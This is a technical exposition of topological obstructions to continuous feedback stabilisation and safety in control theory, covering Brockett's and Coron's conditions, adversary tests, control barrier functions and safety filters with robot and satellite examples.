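Roger Brockett proved the basic result in 1983. If a continuous control law with unique trajectories makes a point x* asymptotically stable, then the velocities f(x, u) available at states in any neighbourhood of x*, however small, include every sufficiently small vector. Brockett assumed a continuously differentiable law, but Kvalheim and Koditschek point out that the proof needs only continuity and unique trajectories.

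For a system on a line, the theorem follows from the intermediate value theorem. A stabilising law must produce a positive velocity somewhere to the left of the target and a negative velocity somewhere to the right. Since the velocity varies continuously, it takes every value between these two, including all values close enough to zero.

The proof in higher dimensions starts from the closed-loop velocity F(x) = f(x, k(x)). Because x* is asymptotically stable, it has a Lyapunov function V, which is smooth, zero at x*, positive at other nearby states and strictly decreasing along their trajectories. For small positive c, the states with V ≤ c form a bounded region B around x*, inside the chosen neighbourhood. Since V decreases along these trajectories, F points into B everywhere on its edge.

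Next, we subtract a small constant vector p from F. The edge is closed and bounded, so on it V falls at some minimum rate ε > 0, and the gradient of V has some maximum length G. Under the new velocity F − p, V changes on the edge at a rate of at most −ε + G|p|. If |p| < ε/G, this rate is negative, so F − p still points into B.

The region B is contractible because following the trajectories of F shrinks it into a small ball around x*, which then shrinks to a point. Its Euler characteristic is therefore 1, so the Poincaré–Hopf theorem gives a state x in B where F(x) − p = 0. At that state f(x, k(x)) = p, so the velocity p is available. The argument works for every p shorter than ε/G, which proves the theorem.

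We can picture p by putting the machine on a conveyor belt that moves with velocity −p. If the belt is slow enough, the machine cannot leave B, and at some point in B it can stand still relative to the room because its own motion cancels the belt's. For example, the law u = −x brings the point robot to the origin when there is no belt. On a belt moving west at 10 centimetres per second, the robot stops 10 centimetres west of the origin, where the law gives a velocity of 10 centimetres per second east.

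The wheeled robot cannot stand still near its goal on a belt that moves south. It would need the velocity (0, ε, 0), which means moving north without turning. The first equation then requires u₁ cos θ = 0, so for any heading less than 90 degrees from east, u₁ = 0 and the robot does not move north. It could hold its place by facing north, but that state is far from the goal. Brockett's condition therefore fails, and no continuous law with unique trajectories can park the robot stably.

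### The nonholonomic integrator

Brockett's own example has three state variables and two actions:

dx/dt = u, dy/dt = v, dz/dt = yu − xv.

The system can never move with velocity (0, 0, ε) for nonzero ε, because the first two components require u = v = 0, which makes dz/dt = 0. This holds at every state, so no continuous control law with unique trajectories can stabilise any point.

The system is nevertheless controllable, meaning that suitable actions can take it from any state to any other. We can set x and y directly. To change z alone, we drive (x, y) around a closed loop, which returns x and y to their starting values. A clockwise loop raises z by twice the area it encloses, and an anticlockwise loop lowers it by the same amount. For example, a clockwise square with sides of 0.1 raises z by 0.02.

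As the error shrinks, these detours become longer relative to it. The shortest loop that corrects an error h in z is a circle of length √(2πh). An error of 0.01 therefore requires a loop of length 0.25, which is 25 times the error, while an error of 0.0001 requires one of length 0.025, which is 250 times the error.

Sontag shows that the parking robot is the same system in other coordinates. One choice is x = θ, the heading; y = x₁ cos θ + x₂ sin θ, the displacement from the goal along the heading; and z = 2(x₁ sin θ − x₂ cos θ) − θy. When the robot faces east, z is −2 times its distance north of the goal, the one error it cannot correct directly.

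Every controllable linear system has a continuous stabilising law, and Kvalheim and Koditschek recall that before 1983 many researchers conjectured something similar for nonlinear systems. Coron (2001), in *On the stabilization of some nonlinear control systems*, recounts that Héctor Sussmann disproved the global version in 1979 with a controllable system that no continuous law stabilises from every starting state. Brockett's example disproved the local version too.

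Many other machines fail Brockett's condition. A driftless system has velocity u₁g₁(x) + … + uₘgₘ(x), so it stands still when the action is zero. Sontag shows that such a system fails the condition whenever there are fewer actions than state variables and the directions g₁, …, gₘ are linearly independent at the goal. Near the goal, some m components of the velocity then determine the action completely. If those components are zero, the action is zero, so the whole velocity is zero.

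A system with fewer actions than state variables can still have a continuous stabilising controller if its directions of motion are not independent at the origin. For example, the system dx₁/dt = x₁u, dx₂/dt = x₂u has one action and two state variables, but its only direction, (x₁, x₂), vanishes at the origin, and the law u = −(x₁² + x₂²) stabilises it.

A system with drift can also fail the condition. Coron considers a satellite whose thrusters produce torques about only two independent axes. Under a mild assumption about its shape and thrusters, the satellite is locally controllable. But it cannot hold its orientation while accelerating about the third axis, because a fixed orientation means zero angular velocity, and without rotation no gyroscopic effects can supply the third torque. With three independent torques, the condition holds and continuous stabilising laws exist.

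### Coron's condition

A system can pass Brockett's test and still have no continuous stabilising law. Sontag gives an example in the plane, which is easiest to write with a complex number z for the state and a real number u for the action:

dz/dt = z²u.

The state can move only along circles that touch the horizontal axis at the origin, or along the axis itself. Every small velocity p is available near the origin, since we can take u = 1 and z = √p. However, to move the state towards the origin, the action must be negative at z = 1 and positive at z = −1. A continuous law must therefore pass through u = 0 on any path between these points that avoids the origin, and the system stops there. *The Stabilization Problem* notes that this produces an extra equilibrium on every circle.

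Jean-Michel Coron published a stronger condition in 1990 that detects this failure. Let Σ be the set of state–action pairs near the goal for which f(x, u) is not zero, and let n ≥ 2 be the number of state variables. If a continuous law stabilises the goal, then

f₍∗₎Hₙ₋₁(Σ) = Hₙ₋₁(ℝⁿ \ {0}).

Hₙ₋₁ denotes a homology group, which records the closed (n − 1)-dimensional surfaces in a space and treats two as equal if together they bound a region of the space. In the plane these surfaces are loops. The group on the right is the integers, because loops around zero are distinguished by how many times they wind around it. The left side is the set of winding numbers of the velocity f(x, u) as (x, u) goes around loops in Σ. The condition is that this set contains every integer, and in particular 1.

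A stabilising law meets the condition. Pairing each state on a small loop around the goal with the action the law chooses there gives a loop in Σ. Sontag credits Mark Krasnosel'skii with the fact that the velocity of any stable closed-loop system can be deformed into −x without passing through zero. Along the loop, the velocity therefore winds around zero once, as −x does. In n dimensions, the corresponding number is (−1)ⁿ.

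For dz/dt = z²u, squaring doubles the winding number of z, so only even winding numbers occur and the condition fails. For the nonholonomic integrator, we need closed surfaces instead of loops. The available velocities never point straight up or down, so no closed surface of them can enclose zero, and the only number that occurs is 0. Coron proved that this condition implies Brockett's, but Brockett's is usually easier to check.

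### Stabilising a set instead of a point

Kvalheim and Koditschek show that accepting any parking position within 10 centimetres and 5 degrees of the ideal one doesn't avoid the problem. Their theorem concerns a compact (closed and bounded) target set A with a nonzero Euler characteristic. If a continuous law with unique trajectories makes A asymptotically stable, then every sufficiently small continuous velocity field X defined near A must match an available velocity at some state x near A, so that f(x, u) = X(x) for some action u.

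The proof follows Brockett's. The region B where V ≤ c now surrounds A and has the same Euler characteristic as A. If that characteristic is nonzero, F must equal X, which is called an adversary, somewhere in B. For the wheeled robot, the adversary can be a slow velocity that always points sideways relative to the robot's current heading. The robot can never match this velocity, so no compact set of states with a nonzero Euler characteristic can be asymptotically stable. The box of acceptable parking positions has Euler characteristic 1, so it cannot be asymptotically stable.

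Letting the adversary vary from place to place also makes the test stricter for single points. Kvalheim and Koditschek give an example with no action, dx/dt = x² − y², dy/dt = 4xy². It passes Brockett's test but never matches the adversary (ε, −εx) for ε > 0. Matching the second component requires x = 0, and the first then requires −y² = ε, which is impossible. Their test is still weaker than Coron's. The system dz/dt = z² (Sontag's example with u fixed at 1) passes their test but fails Coron's.

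A target with Euler characteristic zero may be possible. If the robot's final heading doesn't matter, the target is a circle of states, one for each heading at the goal position. The following law reaches it:

u₁ = −(x₁ cos θ + x₂ sin θ), u₂ = 1.

The robot turns at a steady rate and drives forwards when the goal is ahead of it and backwards when the goal is behind. The motion is linear in coordinates that turn with the robot, and solving it shows that the distance to the goal shrinks on average like e^(−t/2), or by a factor of about 23 per full turn. The robot ends up spinning on the spot at the goal.

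Jongeneel, Scolamiero and Johansson (2026), in *On Necessary Conditions for Feedback Stabilizability*, discuss a similar law, based on an example by Abdol-Reza Mansouri, for a slightly modified nonholonomic integrator. It also works for the original. With r² = x² + y², the law is

u = −yz − x(r² − 1), v = xz − y(r² − 1).

Substituting this law gives dr/dt = −r(r² − 1) and dz/dt = −r²z, so every state off the z-axis converges to the circle r = 1, z = 0. The law cannot steer the system to a chosen point on that circle. For example, a system that starts at (1, 0, 0.5) moves half a radian around the circle as z falls to zero, and stays there.

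For targets with Euler characteristic zero, a different test sometimes gives an answer. *Obstructions to Asymptotic Stabilization* (Kvalheim, 2022) proves that if two velocity fields make the same compact set asymptotically stable, then near but outside the set, one can be deformed into the other without vanishing at any stage. This extends Coron's condition to every compact set.

Kvalheim applies the test to a system with one action on a Möbius band, whose target is the band's middle circle. Along a curve close to that circle, the direction in which the system can move makes two full turns relative to the direction towards the circle. A continuous controller that stabilises the circle would require zero net turns, so no such controller exists. In other cases the test is uninformative. For example, it cannot distinguish an attracting periodic orbit from a repelling one.

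### Robots that cannot slow down

So far the available actions have included small ones, but some machines cannot slow down, and for them the tests can disagree. Kvalheim (2023), in *Relationships Between Necessary Conditions for Feedback Stabilizability*, considers a point in the plane that can move in any direction but only at speed 1. It fails the adversary test because it can't match any velocity slower than 1. But it passes the extended form of Coron's condition, which depends only on how the velocities wind around zero. Kvalheim proves that any system that passes the extended Coron condition also passes the adversary test if the actions at each state form a vector space, the state space is orientable (unlike the Möbius band) and the target has a nonzero Euler characteristic.

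Jongeneel and colleagues explain the exception using the law u = −x/|x|, which moves the point straight to the origin at speed 1. From 2 metres away, the point arrives after 2 seconds. The law is continuous everywhere except at the origin, where they apply Aleksei Filippov's rule that the velocity at a jump may be any average of the nearby velocities. Zero is one such average, so the point can stay at the origin, which is asymptotically stable. Coron's condition allows for this mildly discontinuous law, although the adversary test correctly rules out a continuous one.

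They then derive an adversary test for laws that may jump on the target set but nowhere else. For a target with nonzero Euler characteristic in ordinary n-dimensional space, the velocities available near the target must include every direction, though the speeds don't matter. The constant-speed point passes this test, but the nonholonomic integrator still fails because it can never move in the direction (0, 0, 1). Allowing jumps elsewhere doesn't help the integrator either if we use Filippov's rule. Coron reports that when the action enters the equations linearly, any system that a discontinuous law stabilises under this rule also has a continuous stabilising law.

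### Passing the tests does not guarantee a law

All these conditions are necessary, but none is sufficient. Jongeneel and colleagues give the simplest counterexample, the system dx/dt = x with no action, in a space of even dimension. Every trajectory except the one at the origin diverges, so the origin is unstable. Yet in the plane the velocity x winds once around zero, just as the velocity −x of a stable system does. In three dimensions the two velocities have winding numbers 1 and −1, so a test that uses the exact number would distinguish them.

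| System | Brockett | Adversary | Coron | Continuous stabilising law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, dx/dt = u | passes | passes | passes | yes |
| Nonholonomic integrator | fails | fails | fails | no |
| dx/dt = x² − y², dy/dt = 4xy² | passes | fails | fails | no |
| dz/dt = z²u, z complex | passes | passes | fails | no |
| dx/dt = x in the plane | passes | passes | passes | no |

*Linear Openness and Feedback Stabilization* (2017) looks for conditions that guarantee a continuous stabilising law. It strengthens Brockett's requirement to linear openness, which roughly means that states and actions within a distance r of the goal produce all velocities up to some fixed multiple of r. Linear openness helps to establish that such a law exists and converges exponentially. It is not sufficient alone, because dx/dt = x also has the property, and no control can stabilise that system. Kvalheim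 poses the open question of whether there is a universal necessary and sufficient condition from which a computer could construct a stabilising law.

### Why a clock helps with parking but not with a pillar

A time-varying law, u = k(t, x), can avoid Brockett's obstruction. If the law repeats with a fixed period, we can treat the clock as an extra state that moves around a circle at constant speed. The target then changes from a point to a circle, made up of the goal paired with every clock reading. A circle has Euler characteristic zero, so the Poincaré–Hopf theorem does not force the machine to stand still anywhere. The spinning robot had the same advantage, with its heading acting as the clock.

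On the conveyor belt, a robot with such a law only has to return to the same state after a whole number of periods. Its own velocity must therefore equal p on average, but it doesn't have to cancel the belt's motion at every instant. The wheeled robot can achieve the required average velocity by manoeuvring, even for sideways motion.

Coron proved in 1992 that this is enough for a large class of driftless systems. His condition uses Lie brackets. A Lie bracket describes the net displacement after moving briefly along one available direction, then along a second, then back along the first and back along the second. For the integrator, these four moves trace the small square that changes only z. If the available directions, their brackets and the brackets of those brackets together span all directions at every state, then some smooth periodic law makes the goal globally asymptotically stable.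 Earlier, Sontag and Sussmann had treated systems with one state variable, and Claude Samson had stabilised the nonholonomic integrator.

Coron's theorem did not provide explicit formulas. Jean-Baptiste Pomet supplied a method in 1992 based on Lyapunov functions that vary with time. For the integrator, we can build such a law from the quantities w = (z − xy)/2 and e = x + w cos t:

u = w sin t − e, v = xw − y + ex cos t.

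Since dw/dt = −xv, the function V = (e² + y² + w²)/2 falls at the rate e² + v². V can stay constant only if e and v stay at zero. Then y and w are constant and x = −w cos t, so v = 0 requires y + w² cos t = 0 at all times. This holds only if y = w = 0, so the system always converges to the goal.

In the parking problem, w has the size of the sideways offset when the robot faces east. The law swings the heading from side to side by about w radians while the robot rolls back and forth in time, as in parallel parking. The swings get smaller as the offset shrinks, so progress slows. Averaged over a cycle, dw/dt is about −w³/4 when w is small. Reducing the offset from 1 metre to 10 centimetres takes roughly three minutes. At 10 centimetres, the heading swings by about 6 degrees to either side and each 6.3-second cycle reduces the offset by only 1.6 millimetres, so reaching 1 centimetre takes another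 five and a half hours.

Other designs can use larger manoeuvres. *Quadratic approximation and time-varying feedback laws* gives a construction for several classical systems that fail Brockett's or Coron's condition. Coron also notes that periodic stabilising laws tolerate small measurement and actuator errors.

Letting the controller vary with time does not remove the obstruction created by a pillar, because the loop argument also applies to time-varying controllers if the goal must be uniformly stable. The point robot can already move at any velocity at each instant, so it gains nothing from producing velocities as averages over time.

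The parking robot faces both obstructions. The clocked law above treats the heading as a number on a line, so it causes the same unwinding as the torque law for a turning body. If the law must give the same command for the same physical heading, the state space includes a circle of headings. *Retraction obstruction to time-varying stabilization* then rules out any continuous clocked law that parks the robot from every starting state with uniform stability.

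## When can a continuous controller not even keep the system safe?

A designer who cannot bring a machine to its goal from every safe start might settle for keeping it in the safe set. For the point robot, some continuous law can always do this by moving the robot away from every edge, however many pillars are in the room. For a wheeled robot it can be impossible because the robot cannot move sideways, which is also why a continuous law cannot park it.

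### The safety theorem

Kvalheim and Koditschek consider a bounded set S of states whose Euler characteristic is not zero. Suppose that a continuous law with unique trajectories makes S strictly forward invariant. Then every sufficiently small continuous velocity field X must match an available velocity somewhere in S. In other words, there is a state x in S and an action u for which

f(x, u) = X(x).

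Therefore, no such law exists if there are arbitrarily small fields that the machine cannot match at any state in S.

If S has a smooth edge and the closed-loop velocity points inward everywhere along that edge, the proof of Brockett's theorem applies directly, with S replacing the region around the goal.

Many practical safe sets have corners, and a trajectory can also start along the edge before curving inward. Kvalheim and Koditschek handle these cases by following all the states of S forward in time. After any positive time, these states fill a smaller region in the interior of S, and this region keeps shrinking towards an attracting set A. This motion deforms S towards A, so S and A have the same Euler characteristic. The earlier theorem about stabilising a set of states then applies to A.

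The theorem also covers bounded sets that have no finite Euler characteristic, such as a floor with infinitely many ever smaller pillars. No continuous control law with unique trajectories makes such a set strictly forward invariant, even for a robot that can move in every direction.

These results can save computing time. Engineers often search for control barrier functions by computer, and a quick check of the safe set's shape and the machine's available velocities can show beforehand that the search will fail.

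### A robot with a camera

Kvalheim and Koditschek apply the theorem to the wheeled robot that films an experiment at the centre of a round arena. Its equations are those of the parking robot, with forward speed u₁ and turning rate u₂. The camera points straight ahead and has a viewing angle of 180 degrees. A state (x₁, x₂, θ) is safe if it meets three conditions:

- The experiment is within 90 degrees of the robot's heading, so x₁ cos θ + x₂ sin θ ≤ 0.
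- The distance from the experiment is between a minimum and a maximum, say 1 metre and 5 metres.
- The robot is outside n obstacles that stand on the floor between these two distances.

The designers want the robot to react only to its current state, and they want a continuous control law to avoid chattering. The safe set can shrink onto a disc with n + 1 holes, so its Euler characteristic is −n, which is nonzero when there is at least one obstacle.

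For the field X, take a small velocity ε to the robot's right, without turning: X = (ε sin θ, −ε cos θ, 0). To match it, the robot would need

u₁ cos θ = ε sin θ and u₁ sin θ = −ε cos θ.

Multiplying the first equation by cos θ and the second by sin θ, then adding them, gives u₁ = 0, which implies ε = 0. So the robot can't match this field at any state for any nonzero ε. By the theorem, no continuous control law with unique trajectories makes the safe set strictly forward invariant.

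Subtracting this field adds a drift that always carries the robot to its left. If a continuous law were strictly safe, there would have to be a state where the robot stands still despite the drift, provided the drift is slow enough. The robot's wheels can't cancel sideways motion, so no continuous law is strictly safe.

Without obstacles the Euler characteristic is 0 and this argument fails. A continuous law then does exist. Let r be the robot's distance from the experiment and ψ the angle between its heading and the direction of the experiment. The law

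u₁ = r − 3, u₂ = −ψ − (r − 3)(sin ψ)/r

gives dψ/dt = −ψ and dr/dt = −(r − 3) cos ψ. The robot turns to face the experiment and settles 3 metres away from it. On a floor where it slides sideways at 1 centimetre per second, it drifts around the experiment about once every half hour, still facing it to within a fraction of a degree. It never has to stand still. An obstacle anywhere on the floor changes the Euler characteristic to −1, and then no continuous law can make the whole safe set strictly forward invariant.

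The camera is essential to this result. If the robot may face in any direction, each permitted position comes with a full circle of headings, and the Euler characteristic is 0 for any number of obstacles. Let h be a smooth function of position that is positive on the permitted floor and zero on its edges, with a non-zero gradient there. Then the law

u₁ = ∇h · (cos θ, sin θ), u₂ = 1

makes the robot spin steadily and drive forwards or backwards, whichever takes it away from the edges. It gives dh/dt = u₁². At an edge, u₁ can be zero only for an instant because the heading keeps turning, so h is positive at all later times and the set is strictly forward invariant.

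Controlling the motors' forces instead of the robot's speeds does not help. Kvalheim and Koditschek prove the same result for a broad class of mechanical systems with rolling constraints, whose states include velocities as well as positions. The result holds whenever one can choose, continuously across all positions, a direction in which the machine cannot move, such as sideways for the wheeled robot.

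### Standing still is safe

The continuous law u₁ = u₂ = 0 keeps the camera robot from hitting anything, because it makes the safe set forward invariant in the plain sense. But by the theorem, no continuous law moves the robot back into the interior of that set from every state on its edge.

If a disturbance makes the robot slip sideways towards an obstacle, a human driver could turn, drive clear and turn back. The theorem implies that no continuous control law based on the current state can choose such a response everywhere on the boundary of the safe set.

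A designer can often avoid the problem by protecting a smaller set. Suppose the only obstacle is a disc of radius 0.5 metres centred 2 metres from the experiment. The ring between 2.6 and 5 metres from the experiment is then free of obstacles. Replacing 3 by 3.8 in the law for the empty arena makes that ring strictly safe, and the robot still faces the experiment to within 90 degrees. However, the robot can no longer use the floor close to the experiment, even on the side away from the obstacle.

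### Three conditions for barrier functions

In March 2026, de Sa and Ames derived similar conditions directly for control barrier functions (CBFs). They assume a closed and bounded safe set with a smooth boundary and a non-zero Euler characteristic. The conditions depend on where a continuous control law satisfies the CBF inequality dh/dt ≥ −α(h), and whether it does so with a margin.

| Where the law satisfies the inequality | Velocity fields that the machine must match | Where it must match them |
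|---|---|---|
| On the safe set | All continuous fields that never point inward on the edge | Somewhere in the safe set |
| On the safe set and just outside it | All sufficiently small continuous fields | In the safe set or as close to it as we like |
| On the safe set, with a margin | All sufficiently small continuous fields | Somewhere in the safe set |

All three proofs follow the same four steps:

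1. Suppose that a continuous law satisfies the inequality, and let F be its closed-loop velocity.
2. Choose a field Z such that F − Z never points outward on the edge.
3. Conclude that F − Z vanishes at some state in the set.
4. At that state, the law's action produces the velocity Z.

The third step needs a small extension of the Poincaré–Hopf theorem, because F − Z may run along the edge instead of pointing inward. De Sa and Ames add a small multiple of a field that does point inward, so the sum vanishes at some state. As the multiple shrinks to zero, these states accumulate at a state where F − Z itself vanishes.

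If the inequality also holds just outside the safe set, the set can be enlarged slightly. On the edge of the enlarged set, h is negative, so the inequality requires h to rise. The velocity there therefore points inward, and still does after a small vector field is subtracted from it.

Unlike Kvalheim and Koditschek's proof, this one doesn't need to assume that trajectories are unique. Brockett-style proofs first derive a Lyapunov function from the stability of the closed-loop system, and that step uses uniqueness. Here the barrier function h is already given and serves the same purpose.

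The first condition never rules out a machine that can stand still at every state. If a vector field Z never points inward on the edge of the set, then −Z never points outward, so Z is zero somewhere in the set. The machine can match Z at that state by standing still.

The other two conditions do rule out some machines that can stand still, because standing still violates the inequality just outside the safe set and satisfies it with no margin on the set's edge. If the corners of the camera robot's safe set are rounded off, no continuous law can satisfy the inequality on a neighbourhood of the set, so a continuous filter cannot steer the robot back after every small violation.

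De Sa and Ames give the example of a satellite that can rotate about two of its own axes but not directly about the third. The state is its attitude, and the actions are the two rotation rates, so no action rotates it about the third axis, even slowly. Therefore, no safe set of attitudes with a smooth edge and a non-zero Euler characteristic has a strict CBF (one with a margin). For example, the set of all attitudes within 30 degrees of a desired one has no strict CBF, because it is a three-dimensional ball with χ = 1.

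A less demanding task avoids the obstruction. Suppose a telescope points along the satellite's third axis and only has to stay within 30 degrees of a star, at any roll angle. The safe set is then a disc of directions, each with a circle of roll angles, so χ = 0. The two available rotations can move the telescope in any direction across the sky, so a continuous law can turn it towards the star and make this set strictly safe.

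### A machine that cannot choose a small action

The first condition in the table can fail if the machine cannot stand still everywhere. De Sa and Ames illustrate this with a point in the plane whose motion obeys

dx/dt = x + u, where the action u must have length exactly 1.

The safe set is the disc |x| ≤ 1. The term x pushes the point outward, but an action aimed at the centre is always strong enough to keep it inside. The function h(x) = 1 − |x|² is a CBF on the disc, since u = −x/|x| gives dh/dt = 2|x|(1 − |x|), which is never negative there.

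Yet no continuous control law keeps the disc safe. The field Z(x) = x points outward on the edge, so by the first condition the machine's velocity would have to equal Z(x) somewhere. That would require u = 0, which isn't allowed.

We can also see this from the actions. At a state x on the edge, the only action that keeps the point from leaving is u = −x, so the action makes one full turn as x goes once around the edge. On a tiny circle around the centre, a continuous law barely changes its action, so the action makes no full turn. Because the action is never zero, the number of turns cannot change as we continuously shrink the edge to the tiny circle, so no continuous law can keep the point from leaving.

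Jongeneel and colleagues later replied that a law with one discontinuity keeps the disc safe. They use u = −x/|x| away from the centre and u = 0 at the centre. The distance r from the centre then obeys dr/dt = r − 1. A point that starts halfway to the edge reaches the centre after about 0.7 seconds, while a point on the edge stays where it is.

The action 0 at the centre does not have length 1, so the motion there is interpreted by Filippov's rule, which allows averages of nearby velocities. A real machine restricted to actions of length 1 would overshoot the centre and reverse repeatedly. If it updated its action every 10 milliseconds, it would jitter within about 1 centimetre of the centre.

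The jump also does not make the disc robustly safe. Outside the disc, even the best action cannot stop the point from moving away, and its distance from the edge grows by a factor of about 2.7 every second. A point that starts 1 millimetre outside is 1 metre outside after 7 seconds. But this law can make a slightly smaller disc, say of radius 0.99, strictly safe, because the point moves inward everywhere on the smaller disc's edge.

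Jongeneel and colleagues attribute the need for a jump to the hole in the set of actions, which is a circle. If shorter actions are also allowed, the continuous law u = −x holds the point still at every state in the disc. They stress that their mild discontinuities do not overcome topological obstructions in general, and that where no continuous law exists, typically no robust discontinuous law of this kind exists either.

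### Safe actions in two separate pieces

In other systems, the shape of the safe set plays no role. Every state has safe actions, but a continuous law cannot select one everywhere. Mestres and Cortés (2024), in *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability*, give an example with state (x, y), a single real action u and the equations

dx/dt = x P(x, u), dy/dt = y P(x, u),

P(x, u) = [(u − 1)² − (x − 1)] · [(u + 1)² + (x − 2)].

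The state can move only directly towards or away from the origin. It moves inward if P is negative and outward if P is positive. The safe set is the disc x² + y² ≤ 10, so on its edge a safe action must make P negative or zero. For some values of x, the safe actions on the edge are:

| x | Lower range of safe actions | Upper range of safe actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.41 to 0.41 | none |
| 1.5 | −1.71 to −0.29 | 0.29 to 1.71 |
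| 3 | none | −0.41 to 2.41 |

The safe pairs (x, u) fill two regions that never touch, each bounded by a parabola, one opening to the left and the other to the right. As the state moves along the edge from x = 0 to x = 3, a continuous control law must start in the lower region and end in the upper one, so its action is unsafe somewhere in between.

At x = 1.5, for example, the actions −1 and 1 both give P = −1.75 and push the state inward, but their average, 0, gives P = 0.25 and pushes it out of the disc. Any law that keeps the state in the disc must keep P at or below zero on the edge, so no continuous law achieves even forward invariance. Unlike the camera robot, this machine has no continuous law that keeps it standing still.

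The example adapts one that Sontag uses about stabilising a system on a line, and a single jump in the control law is enough in both cases. Here, the law u = −1 for x < 1.5 and u = 1 otherwise makes P negative everywhere in the disc, so the state always moves towards the origin. Both actions are safe whenever x is between 1 and 2, so a small error in measuring x is harmless. A slow actuator could still be a problem, because it passes through the unsafe action 0 on its way from 1 to −1. Sontag also describes systems on a line for which every stabilising law needs infinitely many jumps.

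### Why averaging safe actions usually works

Mestres and Cortés note that their example meets all but one of the usual conditions for a continuous safe law. The safe set is closed and bounded, and at every state on its edge, some action satisfies the CBF inequality with a margin. The exception is that the action enters the equations nonlinearly.

For many machines the action enters linearly, so that dx/dt = f₀(x) + u₁g₁(x) + … + uₘgₘ(x). The requirement with a margin is then

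∇h · f₀ + u₁ ∇h · g₁ + … + uₘ ∇h · gₘ > −α(h).

At a fixed state, this is a linear inequality in u. The actions that satisfy it form a half-space, or the whole space if the action has no effect on h there. In either case, any weighted average of safe actions is also safe, so the safe actions cannot form separate pieces.

De Sa and Ames use this property to construct a smooth safe law, by a method that goes back to Zvi Artstein. They choose a safe action at each state. Because the inequality holds with a margin, the action is also safe throughout a small patch around that state. The patches overlap and cover the whole safe set. The law blends their actions with smooth weights that sum to 1 and fade to zero at the edge of each patch. At any state, only actions that are safe there have a positive weight, so the blend is also safe.

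The same construction works if the actions are limited to a disc or a box, as long as some permitted action satisfies the inequality with a margin. It fails if every action must have length exactly 1, because the average of two different actions is then shorter than 1.

The margin matters even if the action enters linearly. Alyaseen, Atanasov and Cortés (2023), in *Continuity and Boundedness of Minimum-Norm CBF-Safe Controllers*, demonstrate this with the system

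dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = x₂² u

and the safe set x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1. We can think of x₁ as the position of a cart and x₂ as its speed, with an air brake as the only way to slow it down. On the right-hand edge, a cart moving to the right is safe only if u ≤ −x₁/x₂². At a speed of 0.1 the action must be about −100 or below, and at a speed of 0.01 about −10,000 or below. No continuous law can do this, because its action would have to stay bounded near the state (1, 0), where the cart is at rest.

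No control law with bounded actions keeps the set safe here, so allowing a jump in the control law doesn't help. With a fixed brake setting u = −c and initial speed v, the cart travels a distance of ln(1 + cvt)/c in time t. This grows without limit, so air resistance alone never stops the cart.

The function h(x) = 1 − x₁² − x₂² is nevertheless a CBF for this system. At (1, 0) the inequality is 0 ≥ 0 for every action, so it holds without a margin. Alyaseen and colleagues show that the law that always picks the smallest safe action can be discontinuous on the edge only at states like this one, where the drift f₀ runs along the edge and the action has no effect on h. These states depend on the dynamics and the safe set but not on the choice of h or α, so the designer can remove them only by changing the safe set or the machine. The result also covers filters that pick the safe action closest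 to a nominal policy's action, because one can measure actions relative to the nominal one.

An ordinary cart, with dx₂/dt = u and the same disc as its safe set, has the same troublesome state. The smallest safe action jumps from −1 to 0 there as the speed changes from slightly positive to slightly negative. But it stays bounded, so another law may still be continuous. For example, the continuous law u = −x₁ keeps h constant, so the cart oscillates without leaving the disc.

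This law has no margin against disturbances, but a tilted safe set allows a law that has one. With h(x) = 1 − x₁² − x₁x₂ − x₂², the safe set is an ellipse whose rightmost state is about (1.15, −0.58), where the cart is already moving back at 0.58 metres per second. At that state and its mirror image on the left, h rises at a rate of 1 whatever the action. Everywhere else on the edge, the action can make h rise. This h is a strict CBF, so a smooth law exists that moves the state inward from every point on the edge.

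## What happens when a safety filter is added to a controller that reaches its goal?

Engineers often design the nominal policy without considering obstacles, then add a CBF filter. Suppose the goal lies inside the safe set and the policy would reach it from every starting state if there were no obstacles. The filter keeps the system safe but may stop it from reaching the goal. If there is a pillar in the room, the loop argument implies that the robot must fail to reach the goal from some starting states. A navigation function limits these failures to a thin set of starting states, but a filter can leave the robot stuck against an obstacle from a whole region of them, even in a convex room with no pillar.

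### The filter's formula

Consider a machine whose action enters linearly, dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where g(x) is a matrix. Under the nominal policy k, its velocity is F(x) = f(x) + g(x)k(x). The filter adds the smallest correction v for which

∇h · (F + gv) ≥ −α(h).

To simplify the inequality, let η = ∇h · F + α(h), which is negative exactly when the nominal action violates it, and let c = gᵀ∇h, which lists how strongly each component of the action affects h. The inequality is then c · v ≥ −η.

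If η ≥ 0, no correction is necessary and v = 0. If η < 0, the permitted corrections form a half-space that does not contain zero, and its edge is perpendicular to c. The point of the half-space closest to zero lies on that edge in the direction of c, so v = sc for some number s with s|c|² = −η. Therefore

v = −η c / |c|² when η < 0, and v = 0 otherwise.

The division causes no problems if h is a strict CBF. Where c = 0, the action doesn't affect h, so the inequality must already hold with a margin, which makes η positive.

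For the point robot, c is ∇h. Beside the pillar at (0, 2), for example, the nominal velocity is (3, −2), ∇h = (0, 4) and η = −8 + 3 = −5. The correction is (0, 1.25), which gives the velocity (3, −0.75) found earlier. Designers can also penalise some components of the correction more than others by minimising vᵀGv for a positive definite matrix G. The correction is then −ηG⁻¹c / (cᵀG⁻¹c).

### Where the robot can get stuck

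Every undesired equilibrium lies on the boundary of the safe set, where h = 0. When the filter is correcting the action, the safety condition dh/dt ≥ −α(h) holds with equality. At an equilibrium dh/dt = 0, so α(h) = 0 and hence h = 0. When the filter is inactive, the system moves at its nominal velocity, which is zero only at the goal.

Mestres and colleagues give the exact condition. A state on the edge is an undesired equilibrium if and only if

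F = −s g gᵀ∇h for some s > 0.

For the point robot, this means F = −s∇h, so the nominal velocity points into the obstacle at right angles to its edge, as it does at (−1, 0) behind the pillar.

The choice of CBF does not affect where these equilibria are. If two CBFs describe the same safe set and have non-zero gradients on its edge, those gradients point the same way there, so the equilibrium condition picks out the same states. Mestres and colleagues add that, for a broad class of CBFs, the choice also doesn't affect whether an equilibrium attracts or repels. The function α only determines how fast the system approaches the edge. To remove an attracting equilibrium, the designer has to change the nominal policy, the weights G or the safe set.

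### A disc between the robot and the goal

Let the point robot's goal be the origin and its nominal action (−ax₁, −bx₂), with positive gains a and b. The obstacle is a disc of radius 1.5 metres centred at (0, 3), directly north of the goal. At an undesired equilibrium on its edge, the nominal action must point at the disc's centre, so

(ax₁, bx₂) = s(x₁, x₂ − 3) for some s > 0.

If x₁ = 0, the candidates are the northernmost point (0, 4.5), which satisfies the equation with s = 3b, and the southernmost point (0, 1.5), which would need s = −b because the nominal action there points away from the disc. If x₁ is not zero, then s = a and x₂ = 3a/(a − b). Such points exist on the disc only if a > 3b.

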